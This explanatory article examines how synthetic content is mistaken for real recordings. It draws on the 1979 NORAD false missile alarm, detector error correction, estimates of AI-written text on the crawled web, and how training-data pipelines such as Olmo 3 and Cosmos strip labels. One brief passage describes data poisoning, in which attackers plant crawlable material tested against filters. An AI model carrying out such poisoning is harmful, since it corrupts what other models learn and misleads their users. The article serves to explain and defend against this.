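# Synthetic content in training data and the detection of fabricated sensor data

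## What does it mean for synthetic data to be taken for a recording?

Synthetic data is text, images, sound, video or measurements that a computer program has generated, whereas a recording is data that a sensor has captured from a real event. Engineers often have good reasons to make synthetic data, such as using a simulator to put a self-driving car through thousands of near-collisions that nobody would want to stage. Synthetic data becomes a problem when a person or an automatic system mistakes it for a record of something that happened. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems learn from very large collections of data, gathered automatically by software that seldom checks how each item was made. The mistake is older than today's AI, and one of the best-documented cases dates from the Cold War.

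### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

In 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, ran its missile-warning computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November its screens falsely showed a mass missile attack on North America. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the episode in a report to President Jimmy Carter. In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded the report to the national security adviser with a covering memorandum.

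Brown wrote that a test attack scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. (The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of Soviet ballistic missiles on the screens at 1,400, presumably including land-based ones.) The operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alerts and checks required for a real mass raid. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command US forces in a nuclear war took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft went into action.

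Sensors that had no connection with the test exposed the error. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes a warning system that relied on two different physical effects. Satellites could detect the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars could track the missile as a solid object. Both were working normally on 9 November. The satellites produced no data that corroborated the launches on the display, and the radars detected no submarine-launched missiles.

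The communication lines also helped. Satellite data went directly to the other main command posts as well as to NORAD, so officers there could compare it with what NORAD's computers were sending them. Brown credits these direct lines with enabling officials at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, to notice anomalies in less than sixty seconds. He says the final judgement that the threat was spurious took under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, and that the transmission of the test data lasted three minutes.

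How the scenario reached the display is less clear. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. The test should have run on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*. After months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force Chief of Staff that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. NORAD later got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report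 by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

### Recordings, simulations and fabrications

A *recording* is data that a sensor produces in response to a real event, such as the infrared signal that a warning satellite picks up from a rocket motor. A *simulation* is output that a program computes from a model of how something behaves. The NORAD scenario was a simulation of how a Soviet attack would look to the warning system.

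*Synthetic content* is the wider term and covers all output from a simulator or a generative model (a program that has learned from examples to produce similar ones), whether or not anyone means to deceive. A street scene from an image generator is synthetic content even if its maker captions it honestly.

*Fabricated sensor data* means readings that someone presents as measurements of certain conditions although they do not reflect those conditions, because a person invented, altered, replayed or induced them. If a plant operator copies last week's emission readings into today's log, the log is fabricated even though a working instrument produced every number in it. The definition requires a human act, so it excludes errors from an instrument that breaks. In June 1980, for example, a faulty chip at NORAD caused two false alarms by writing the digit 2 into messages where zeros belonged.

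### Synthetic and false are different things

Whether an item is synthetic is a separate question from whether it is false, though people often confuse the two. An item is synthetic or recorded depending on how it was produced. It is false only if somebody attaches a false claim to it, for example that these missiles are in flight now. The NORAD scenario was equally synthetic on the test computer and on the live display, but on the test computer it deceived nobody, because everyone there knew what it was. It became a false warning, with its content unchanged, when it appeared on a screen that officers had good reason to read as a report from the sensors.

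A genuine recording can also give a false picture of what it is meant to measure. Suppose someone holds a heat source to a weather station's thermometer, as is suspected in a Paris case discussed later. The thermometer works and accurately records the hot air around it, but the reading is false as a statement about the city's temperature.

A warning system can produce a false alarm from real sensor data that nobody has tampered with. Five weeks before the November alarm, the military assistant to the national security adviser took a call at four in the morning about a reported missile launch from a submarine off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar at Mount Hebo had picked up an old rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, and the system had generated a false launch and impact report from the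 real echo.

If used to clean up data, even a perfect test for synthetic content would therefore pass the heated thermometer and the Mount Hebo echo. It would also flag every honestly labelled simulation, including those that engineers want to keep. In November 1979, the officers established within minutes that the warning was false by checking whether independent sensors agreed with it, although months later investigators were still trying to work out how the scenario had reached the display.

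A scenario written to exercise a warning system presumably unfolds much as an attack would, so inspecting the display alone would probably have helped them less than it did the following June. Hart and Goldwater report that in June the numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts saw different attacks, so the data looked wrong even before anyone consulted the sensors.

### Four routes into the data

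An AI system's counterpart to the warning display is its training data, the examples from which it learns. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the values slightly to make the correct one more probable. This procedure never checks the text against the world, so an invented temperature reading changes the values in the same way as a measured one.

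Much of the training text comes from crawlers. A crawler is a program that starts from a list of web addresses, downloads each page, and adds the links it finds there to the list. Common Crawl, a public archive of pages gathered this way, is a widely used source of training text for language models. A crawl establishes only that a certain server returned a certain page at a certain time. It is an accurate recording of the web in that sense, but it doesn't show whether a person wrote the page or whether anything described on it happened.

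Synthetic or false material can end up among the recordings by four routes.

Synthetic data can be taken for a recording when it loses its label, as in the NORAD case. The test data was distinguished from live data mainly by its location, and that distinction was lost when the data moved. The June 1980 alarms involved a related weakness. NORAD checked its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts, so a single bad component could make a line check look like a warning of an attack. NORAD then gave the line checks their own format. Labels can also be lost on the web. A studio may post a rendered video of a flood with a caption identifying it as a rendering, and a data pipeline (the automatic steps that turn crawled pages or sensor feeds into a training set) may keep the video and drop the caption.

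**Unlabelled accumulation.** Synthetic text can gradually build up in a training set without any accident. Shops publish machine-written product descriptions and site owners publish machine translations, most of them without a label because their readers have little use for one. Each page may be harmless and even accurate. Crawlers collect these pages along with everything else, and the people building the training set take them for human writing. This is usually called *contamination*.

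Someone may **plant** material where a crawler will find it, to change what a model learns. This is called *data poisoning*. Unlike accumulation, it involves an attacker who chooses the content and location and can test the material against known filters before releasing it.

Sensor data can be falsified before it is collected. Someone may heat the thermometer, edit the log or replay an old signal, and the pipeline then processes the false reading as designed. Careful labelling later does not help, because the label "reading from station 12" is correct.

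The routes can combine. For example, someone might heat a sensor because a forecasting model will later train on its readings. It still helps to distinguish the routes, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Preserving labels would have prevented the NORAD alarm, but it doesn't protect against a warmed thermometer. Comparing the thermometer's readings with those from neighbouring stations may expose the tampering, but that check can't be applied to a product description.

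### How a detector is scored

When labels are missing, the obvious option is a detector, a test or trained model that classifies an item as synthetic or genuine from its content alone. Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates because the detector flags more items.

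Missile warning involves the same trade-off. Hart and Goldwater say that keeping the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the staff with irrelevant signals is a continuing problem. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Attacks are so rare that almost every alarm from even an excellent system will be false.

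The same arithmetic applies to training data. For illustration, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% might screen a million items.

| Share of items that are synthetic | Synthetic items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Synthetic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.05% |
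| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.005% |

The detector is the same in every row. When half the items are synthetic, its flags are nearly always right, but almost a twentieth of the items left after filtering are still synthetic. When one item in a thousand is synthetic, more than nine in ten flagged items are genuine, so deleting them all discards mostly good data. In general, if *p* is the synthetic share, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Judging how likely a flag is to be correct therefore requires knowing roughly how much of the collection is synthetic, as well as how accurate the detector is.

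Researchers often want to estimate that amount. The share of items flagged, *q*, is a poor estimate by itself, because a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 1% of a collection that contains nothing synthetic. Rearranging the same quantities gives a correction: *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). With the rates above, a collection in which the detector flags 1.94% of items has a synthetic share of 1%. But if the false positive rate on that collection is really 1.9%, perhaps because its genuine texts are more formulaic than those on which the developers tested the detector, the same flags give an estimate of about 0.04%. When the synthetic share is small, an estimate of it depends mainly on how well the researchers know their false positive rate.

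## How much of the crawled web is AI-generated?

About 24% of the text pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2026 contained writing that an AI system had produced or edited. This estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, starting in January 2019. The estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes login screens and single short posts. The share barely changed before early 2023, then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

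Other published figures range from about 10% to about 50%. The lowest, for English-language pages, comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The highest, for new articles, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the digital marketing agency Graphite. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied newly published websites using Internet Archive copies. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) looked for whole sites that consist mostly of machine-written text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes to a 2022 Europol report a forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The figures above are all far below that, at least for text.

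Most of these researchers used detectors from Pangram, a company that trains classifiers on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Open Pangram is its freely available model. The open-source detector Binoculars needs no labelled examples because it measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Detector | Date of latest figure | AI share |
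|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, Common Crawl | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 10%, uncorrected |
| He and colleagues | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose, Common Crawl | Binoculars, combined over 15 pages | January–July 2026 | 20.9% of sites |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, Common Crawl | Open Pangram and Binoculars | August 2026 | 23.6%, corrected |
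| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites, Internet Archive | Pangram v3 | First half of 2025 | 35%, uncorrected |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles, Common Crawl | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9%, uncorrected |

### Why the figures differ

The age of the pages makes the biggest visible difference to the measured AI share. A crawl includes pages from long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which lower the share. In Bestvater and colleagues' sample from July 2026, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues also found a share of 35% for new websites a year earlier. The two figures are less comparable than they appear because, according to the methodology notes to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the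 Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

Graphite's 50% figure covers a narrower set of pages. Graphite kept a page only if the page's code labelled it as an article, it had a publication date and at least 100 words, and a classifier confirmed that it was an article or listicle. These criteria select the blog posts and search-oriented guides that a language model can produce cheaply, and exclude shop pages and directories.

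In *DeGenTWeb*, He and colleagues count sites, so a small blog counts as much as a large retailer. Judging whole sites makes the classification much more reliable. With one page per site, their method missed about 15% of the AI-dominated sites in their test set, but with 15 pages it missed only 1.5%, and it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. One of the wrongly flagged sites hosts the Bible, which appears so often in language models' training data that the detector rates it as highly predictable. However, the researchers generated the test set's AI sites themselves. They also describe their 20.9% figure as a lower bound because Binoculars fails to identify text from the newest models. On real web pages from recent crawls, Visokay and colleagues similarly found that Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

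The studies also disagree about what to count as AI text. Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a language model then edited. Graphite counts an article only if most of it is AI text. The study by He and colleagues aims to exclude human writing that a model has polished. When they had language models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites, their classifier labelled at most three of the sites as AI-dominated. These differences matter to anyone who reads 24% as a measure of contamination, because a resident's account of a flood still comes from someone who saw it, even if a chatbot tidied up the text.

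Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, so a study restricted to English should find more AI text than one of the whole web. Yet Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found only 10%, using English pages from the same archive and the same detector. Part of the reason is that they included short pages and scored each page's entire body text, whereas Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other boilerplate. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this step, and with all English pages included, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19%. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. The two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

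### Correcting for detector error

To turn a flagged share into a true share, researchers can use the correction from the previous section, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction. They usually write it in terms of sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

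Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 10% of a sample as AI-generated. The true share is then (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.79, or 11.4%. The missed AI pages outnumber the false alarms, so the raw figure is slightly too low.

Small changes in specificity can undo that conclusion. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 0.80.

| Flagged share | True share if specificity is 0.99 | If 0.97 | If 0.955 |
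|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | below zero | below zero |
| 10% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% |

A corrected share below zero means the assumed false positive rate is higher than the flagged share, so the two numbers cannot both be right for that sample. Specificity matters most when AI text is rare, but sensitivity matters more when the flagged share is 50%. At that share, with specificity at 0.99, lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the corrected share from 62% to 71%.

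Researchers can measure the detector's specificity by running it on pages from before 2022. Capable language models were not yet in wide use, so almost every flag on such a page is a mistake. Visokay and colleagues did this with 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

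Open Pangram's flags on the old pages were almost certainly errors. To check whether some of the flagged pages contained early machine text, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of Wikipedia articles from before GPT-3.5, the model series behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. Allowing for 1% false positives, this would put the true AI-generated share at about 4% or more, and higher if the detectors missed any.

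The correction barely changes Graphite's result. Graphite's three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of the articles that Graphite had current models write. At those rates, a flagged share of 49.9% corresponds to a true share of about 49.6%. The correction has a larger effect on Pew Research Center's figure. Pew reports that Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues measured its sensitivity as 0.72 on one English benchmark. Together, these rates would raise Pew's figure from 10% to about 12.7%. This check is rough because the two Open Pangram measurements used different thresholds, but it indicates that detector error alone does not explain why Pew's figure is so much lower than Graphite's.

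To measure how much AI text a detector misses, researchers need texts that they know a model wrote, since old pages contain hardly any AI text. The result depends on which texts they choose. Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram's sensitivity on fully AI-generated English as 0.90 when they included texts resembling the detector's training data, and 0.73 when they left those out. Using the higher number would have understated the AI share by roughly a fifth. In other languages the detector detected only 36% of the test texts, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the validation sets covered.

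Nobody has a large sample of pages from after 2022 that is certain to be human-written. If people start to write more like chatbots, or if site templates change, the false positive rate may drift, and a rise in flags could then mean more AI text or more mistakes. To account for this, Visokay and colleagues allow each detector's error rates to shift once, after the control period. Under that assumption, versions of their statistical model that let the AI share vary over time gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2% for August 2026. In a small pilot, they instead let the false positive rate drift continuously, and the share at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data which approach was right. Their published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore much narrower than the real uncertainty about the AI share.

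### Where AI text is most common

The differences between kinds of site are more reliable than the overall level, because the kinds stay in the same order in nearly every version of the model. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it. The most central group has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. In August 2026, 11.6% of its pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group. That group makes up 90% of all domains and includes small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. The two least central groups together hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

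The ending of a site's address is also a good predictor of AI-generated text. The estimates are 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. Adjusting for language, page length and centrality narrows the gaps but leaves .com clearly ahead. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order at lower levels, with 9.4% for .com pages in 2026 and around 1% for educational and government ones. Their government figure, 0.76% of 669 pages, is only five pages, and a detector with a false positive rate near 1% could easily flag that many by mistake.

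Visokay and colleagues also estimate that pages of 300 words or more contain AI text twice as often as pages under 150 words. They assumed that the detectors are equally sensitive at all lengths, but detectors tend to do worse on short texts, which may explain some of the difference.

AI-generated text is more common on English pages than on pages in other languages, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap persists when Visokay and colleagues compare pages with the same length, centrality and type of address, and it has widened since early 2023, when it was less than one percentage point. Brooks and colleagues also found lower shares among new Wikipedia articles in German, French and Italian than among English ones. But the estimate for pages without English depends on a single detector that misses most AI text in other languages. That estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% in the versions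 of the model that allow the detectors' error rates to shift.

Because of these differences, two training sets built from the same crawl can contain very different amounts of AI text. A collection of government pages would contain little, while a broad sample of English-language commercial pages would probably exceed the 24% average.

### Has growth stalled?

Graphite says the AI-generated share of new articles has levelled off. In its data, the share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% for five quarters, from early 2025 to early 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported this as a levelling-off of AI writing on the web. Visokay and colleagues, however, find that growth nearly doubled over roughly the same period.

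The two results can both be true, because Graphite measures what people publish each quarter and Visokay and colleagues measure everything online. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-generated, the AI share of new pages stays at 50%, while the AI share of all pages rises from zero to 8.3% after one year, 14.3% after two and 18.8% after three.

In this example, though, each year's increase is smaller than the last, so a steady AI share of new pages would explain continued growth but not, by itself, faster growth. One plausible explanation is that other kinds of page are catching up with articles. Professional publishers adopted language models early, and the dog-walking services and hair salons in the least central part of the web may be adopting them now. Consistent with this, the AI share of bilingual pages grew by 2.7 points a year until January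 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, which would raise the total without adding new articles.

Detector error could also distort either trend. Graphite tested its detectors on unedited articles from three language models, but not on AI drafts that a person had edited. If such editing has become more common, the detectors may be missing a growing number of AI articles, which would account for part of the apparent plateau. Conversely, some of the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues report could come from a rising number of false positives, as their pilot showed.

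Two other studies suggest that the total kept growing. In Pew's samples, the flagged share of .com pages rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in 2026. This is weak confirmation because Pew also used Open Pangram. The study by He and colleagues used only Binoculars, which makes different mistakes, and also found steady growth, from 2.0% of sites in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. The data from Dolezal and colleagues end in May 2025, too early to show whether growth continued. The AI share of the whole crawled web was probably still rising in mid-2026. The plateau in new articles is plausible, but the evidence comes from one agency. Graphite hypothesises that publishers lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results.

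### Images, audio, video and measurements

These percentages cover only text and cannot be used as estimates of the synthetic share of images, audio, video or published datasets of measurements. Dolezal and colleagues, who studied only text, wrote in April 2026 that similar web-scale studies of other media were urgently needed. They said earlier work on AI-generated content had often dealt with images and video, but most analyses covered only a limited part of the internet, such as one social media platform.

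Researchers could probably use the same method for photographs as for text, estimating false positives from pictures taken before image generators became common. This is harder for instrument readings, because people were inventing and altering them long before language models existed, and scientists have published simulated data for decades. There is therefore no year before which a researcher can assume that every reading is genuine. A count of fabricated readings would need another baseline, such as records from stations with independently inspected instruments.

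## How does synthetic material get through a training-data pipeline?

Synthetic pages mostly get through because a training-data pipeline doesn't test for them. Its filters check whether a page is long enough, in the right language, free of spam and similar to text that the developers consider good. Some steps also remove clues that a person could use to work out where a page came from. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of crawlable pages contain AI text, so a good deal of it now reaches the first filter.

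Suppose a county emergency office publishes a web page for an earthquake drill. The page has several paragraphs about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake, a table of simulated readings from twelve seismic stations, and a link to the same readings as a data file. A banner across the top reads "EXERCISE: simulated data". A local blogger later copies the text, and a student uploads the data file to a public repository. Both leave out the banner, without meaning to deceive anyone.

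### Text, step by step

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes its training data along with its language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute built the data for its Olmo 3 models. The web pages came from 104 Common Crawl collections, ending in December 2024.

| Step | Web documents left | What decides whether a page stays | Evidence of origin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
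| Fetching and text extraction | 252.6 billion | A server returned the page | Layout, headers, footers, often the date |
| Rule-based filters, including language | 38.8 billion | Length, letters, repetition, spam, English | Nothing more from the pages that stay |
| Removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | Whether a later crawl holds a near-identical page | Other copies and their addresses, repeated passages |
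| Quality scoring and mixing | 3.15 billion | Topic and resemblance to chosen examples | Nothing more from the pages that stay |

The evidence is most complete just after the crawler fetches the page. Common Crawl stores the page's code with its address, so anyone who opened the file would find the banner and see that the page came from the county's site.

The banner probably disappears during text extraction. Extraction software separates the main text from the menus and adverts around it, because a model learns little from millions of copies of the same menu. The Olmo team used an extractor called Resiliparse. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another data set built with the same tool and lists headers among the things the tool removes. Whether the label reaches the training set therefore depends on where it appears on the page. The warning would probably have survived if the office had put it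 in the first sentence instead.

Other clues disappear at the same stage or soon after. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse does not reliably recover a page's publication date, so its developers added a second extractor. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) deletes web addresses in the text, which would remove a link from the drill page to the exercise plan.

The next filters use simple rules. The Olmo team first removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. This is the only filter that uses a page's origin, but it separates respectable sites from disreputable ones, so a county government's site would pass. The team then removed pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily or contained common spam phrases. Under the typical thresholds given in *FineWeb2* (2025), a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, at most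 one symbol for every ten words, and no more than 10% of its characters in duplicate lines.

These rules might reject the drill page if it consisted mainly of station readings, because it would have too few letters, but they would treat a page of genuine readings the same way. With enough prose around the table, both pages would pass. Language identification would also keep the drill page, since it is in English and the Olmo team kept English pages.

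### How removing duplicates can remove the warning

About two thirds of the remaining Olmo documents were exact copies of others. The team found them by computing a short code for each text, called a hash, which is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different otherwise.

Near-copies need another method. The standard one breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences and divides the number of sequences that two documents share by the number of distinct sequences in both together. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity:

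J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so the Olmo team used a shortcut called MinHash. The software gives every word sequence a pseudo-random number and records the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with different random numbers quickly identifies likely matches, which the team then compared directly.

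Suppose the drill page's banner survived extraction. The page has 400 distinct word sequences, eight of which include words from the banner, and the blogger's copy has the other 392. Their similarity is 392/400, or 98%, well above the team's 75% target for near-duplicates among academic PDFs. From each group of near-duplicates, the team kept the web page with the latest crawl date, regardless of which page was the source. If the crawler reached the blog last, the pipeline would delete the labelled original and keep the unlabelled copy. The labelled version would survive if the crawler revisited the county's page after the blog.

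A third pass removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one occurrence of each. A short banner would survive this step alone, but the team also removed short stretches of text between longer repeated ones, so a banner between a standard menu and a standard legal notice could be removed too.

### What a quality score rewards

After removing duplicates, developers often score the remaining pages for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, from Apple's machine-learning researchers, describes the usual approach. Developers choose a small set of good documents, train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web text, and score every page by how closely it resembles the good set. The score depends heavily on which documents they choose.

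The Olmo team used four collections as good examples. One, ELI5, contains posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other three contain a lot of text written by language models: OpenHermes-2.5, which *Gaperon* (2025) describes as synthetically generated instructions; UltraChat, which consists of generated dialogues; and WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one of its two classifiers partly on synthetic text that its developers had selected as high quality. Web pages written by chatbots could plausibly score well on such classifiers.

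There is some direct evidence that rewriting by a language model raises quality scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational a text is from 0 to 5. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers showed larger increases. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of documents that had originally scored 2 or less passed after rewriting, depending on the classifier.

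The rewritten versions may have been easier to learn from, so a higher score was not necessarily a mistake, but it gave no new reason to believe what the page said. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria a language model had used to rate the classifier's training data. The people's ratings were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had chosen the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

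Some developers do check whether pages are true. The filtering models in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) score each page for factual accuracy, along with grammar, coherence and other qualities. Such a filter might catch a page that puts Paris in Italy. It would have more trouble with the drill page, because the model can check the readings only against the rest of the page and what it learned in training, and plausible readings from a plausible earthquake contradict neither. It could catch the error if the page gave a date and the model had learned enough about real earthquakes on that date.

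Developers also record simpler signals. Those in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) include a page's length, number of sentences, share of words in capitals and probability of containing substantive science. If a pipeline penalised capitals, a banner that repeated EXERCISE several times would slightly lower the labelled page's chances of getting through but would not affect the unlabelled copy.

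### Mixing, and synthetic text that developers add themselves

The final step sets how often each page appears in training. The Olmo team divided its web documents into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels. It chose the topic proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would perform best on a set of benchmark tasks. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science and technology. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A well-written account of an earthquake that never happened could therefore fall under a favoured topic and appear in training several times.

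Developers deliberately include much of the synthetic text in a modern training set. After the main phase of training, the Olmo team continued training on a smaller mixture of 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). About 58% of them came from sources the team labels synthetic, such as generated mathematics problems and programming exercises. The developers know what this text is and can test whether it helps, so it is not contamination.

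Deliberate rewriting can return rejected pages to the training data. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a language model to write better versions of low-quality pages that filtering would discard, then mixing the results with ordinary web text in equal amounts. It reports that this improved the trained models overall. If the drill page had failed the quality filter because of its clumsy prose, this process could have returned it as a fluent report of an earthquake. The developers would know that a model had written the new version, but not that the original described a drill.

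### Video

Developers of video models have a stronger reason to exclude some synthetic material. NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video of how a physical scene might unfold, for use in developing robots and self-driving cars. A model trained on cartoons might generate objects that move as if there were no gravity.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA excluded game footage and animation from the general training video for the first version of Cosmos. Researchers drew up a list of video types and used a model that can interpret images to assign a type to each sample clip, based on eight frames. They trained a smaller classifier on these labels, then removed types that might lead to poor quality or unrealistic motion. The description gives no error rate for the classifier. Because a model assigned the labels based on how the frames looked, a game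 realistic enough to pass for film could get through. NVIDIA also planned for "synthetically rendered" video to make up 4% of the data, but it does not explain how this fits with the exclusion. Perhaps the researchers wanted renderings that looked physically realistic and rejected the rest.

The next version used a much stricter pipeline. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA cut more than six billion clips to about 200 million. The filters removed clips with poor picture quality, unsuitable motion or too much on-screen text. A content classifier then identified video games, cartoons, animations and synthetic patterns, which NVIDIA excluded to keep the data close to the physical world. Specialised collections for fields such as robotics and driving went through different filters.

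By June 2026, NVIDIA was deliberately adding large amounts of synthetic material to its training data. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), synthetic images make up 36% of the image mixture for the middle stage of training. Synthetic video includes simulated collisions, robots, traffic, digital humans and warehouse accidents, because recordings of such scenes are scarce. For most synthetic images in the earlier stage, NVIDIA required a minimum photorealism score, which keeps the images that look most like photographs. The paper does not list game footage or animation among the reasons for rejecting video, but it names only a few of the roughly 100 filtering tags.

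Other developers want game footage. *Building Pretraining Data for World Models* (2026) describes two systems, Matrix-Game 3.0 and DreamX-World, whose training data combines scenes from a game engine, recorded gameplay and real video. A clip that NVIDIA would have excluded in 2025 is useful to these developers because the game software can record the exact camera position and the player's actions. The clip becomes a problem if someone republishes it without saying that it came from a game.

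Video also loses its labels in processing. Suppose the drill page includes a rendered video of a bridge collapsing, with "computer simulation" in the caption. The first Cosmos pipeline re-encoded every clip in a standard format and had a model write a new description from eight frames. NVIDIA used these instead of the descriptions on the original web pages, which vary in style. The new caption might accurately describe a bridge swaying and falling without mentioning that the video was computer-generated. In *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA stored the original captions with the raw files, but again used a model to write the captions for training.

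On-screen text may protect a clip from this or get it removed. The 2025 pipelines rejected clips with too much added text, so a large "SIMULATION" label could have kept the bridge video out. *Cosmos 3* lists text overlays as a minor fault, which NVIDIA flagged but allowed in early training. Among near-identical clips, the 2025 pipelines kept the one with the highest resolution, so a higher-resolution copy with the label cropped out would replace the labelled original.

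### Entrances that bypass the filters

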